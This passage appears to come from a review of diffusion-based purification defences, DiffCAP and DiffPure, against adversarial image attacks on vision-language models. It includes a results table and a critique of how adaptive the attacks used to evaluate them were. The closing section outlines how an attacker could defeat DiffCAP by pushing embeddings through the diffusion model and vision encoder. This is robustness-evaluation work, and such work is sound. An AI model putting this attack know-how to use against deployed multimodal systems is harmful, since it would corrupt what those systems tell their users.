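In DiffCAP's settings, a change of 2/255 to every value of a 224-by-224 image has an L2 norm of about 6.1 on the colour scale from −1 to 1. Even if the classifier were right 99% of the time and chose the second most likely label the other 1%, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6 on that scale, which it reaches at about $t = 0.45$. At DiffPure's timestep of 0.075, the standard deviation is only a tenth of that, and DiffCAP usually stops even earlier.

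The theorem also assumes that the same two probabilities hold at every timestep up to 1, where less than 1% of the image's contrast is left and no real classifier could recognise much. The proof is consistent with the idea that noise weakens a perturbation, but it can't explain why DiffCAP works with so little noise.

A second theorem is that the embedding changes less between steps as noise accumulates. This happens with both clean and attacked images, so a steady embedding doesn't prove that the perturbation is gone. The threshold depends on the calibration, and an attack unlike those used in calibration could need a different value.

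### Captions, questions and small print

The next table shows results for LLaVA, a vision-language model with seven billion weights. CIDEr scores the model's captions against human-written ones for photographs in the COCO dataset, and it can exceed 100. TextVQA, which tests questions about text in images, is scored as a percentage. Each cell gives the result on clean images, then at 2/255 and 4/255.

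| Defence | COCO captions | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| FARE, an adversarially trained encoder | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |
| JPEG-DL, a trainable compression layer | 113.3 / 106.4 / 77.2 | 34.6 / 27.2 / 21.1 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 4.9 / 3.4 | 36.1 / 2.1 / 1.4 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 108.4 / 105.0 | 20.9 / 22.0 / 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 119.6 / 116.9 | 28.3 / 29.0 / 28.9 |

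The attacks in this table did not account for the purifiers, so DiffPure and DiffCAP score about the same on attacked images as on clean ones. Comparing them therefore mostly measures how much content each preserves. FARE is part of the model, so the attack presumably targeted it directly, and its lower scores are a weak reason to prefer purification.

The table is more useful for judging how much content purification removes. Purification does little harm to captions because they describe large objects. Questions about text in an image depend on strokes a few pixels wide, and DiffPure lowers the score for these questions on clean images from 37.1 to 20.9. DiffCAP adds less noise and scores 28.3, but JPEG-DL does better on clean images than either.

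CLIPure fails for a different reason. It purifies an embedding instead of the image, and only the entry that summarises the whole picture. Fu and colleagues point out that a language model writes its captions mostly from the other entries, which CLIPure does not purify.

The DiffCAP paper also tested the method against attacks that took the defense into account, using BPDA at 8/255. LLaVA's caption score on COCO was 122.2 on clean images, 115.9 under BPDA and 114.9 when the attack also used EOT. The largest drop was for OpenFlamingo, from 92.4 to 79.9 on COCO under BPDA.

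This is better than no adaptive test, but BPDA greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness on CIFAR-10, and the attack may be weak here too. Adding EOT raised DiffCAP's score in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, even though averaging over random runs should help the attacker. BPDA also gives the attacker no gradient for the stopping rule.

In a further test on MiniGPT-4, the attacker used a separate CLIP encoder to build an attack that would make the model produce a chosen caption, which is realistic for someone without access to the model. DiffCAP removed most of the attack's effect. The responses' average similarity to the chosen caption was 0.42 without an attack, 0.73 under attack, and 0.47 when DiffCAP purified the attacked images.

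### Stronger tests are within reach

Among the speech and vision-language defenses, only AudioPure and the noise predictor were tested against attacks that computed gradients through the purifier. DAP was tested against attackers who didn't know about the purifier, and DiffCAP's best evidence comes from BPDA. None of these attacks matches the one that Lee and Kim recommend for images, which uses 4,000 purifications per input.

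That attack is computationally feasible for speech. It would need 12,000 network calls per recording against three-step AudioPure, compared with 400,000 per image against DiffPure on CIFAR-10. DiffCAP is harder to test because its diffusion model is large and the language model behind it is larger still. But an attacker could probably spoil the caption by pushing the purified image's embedding away from that of the original image, which requires passing the gradient only through the diffusion model and the vision encoder.
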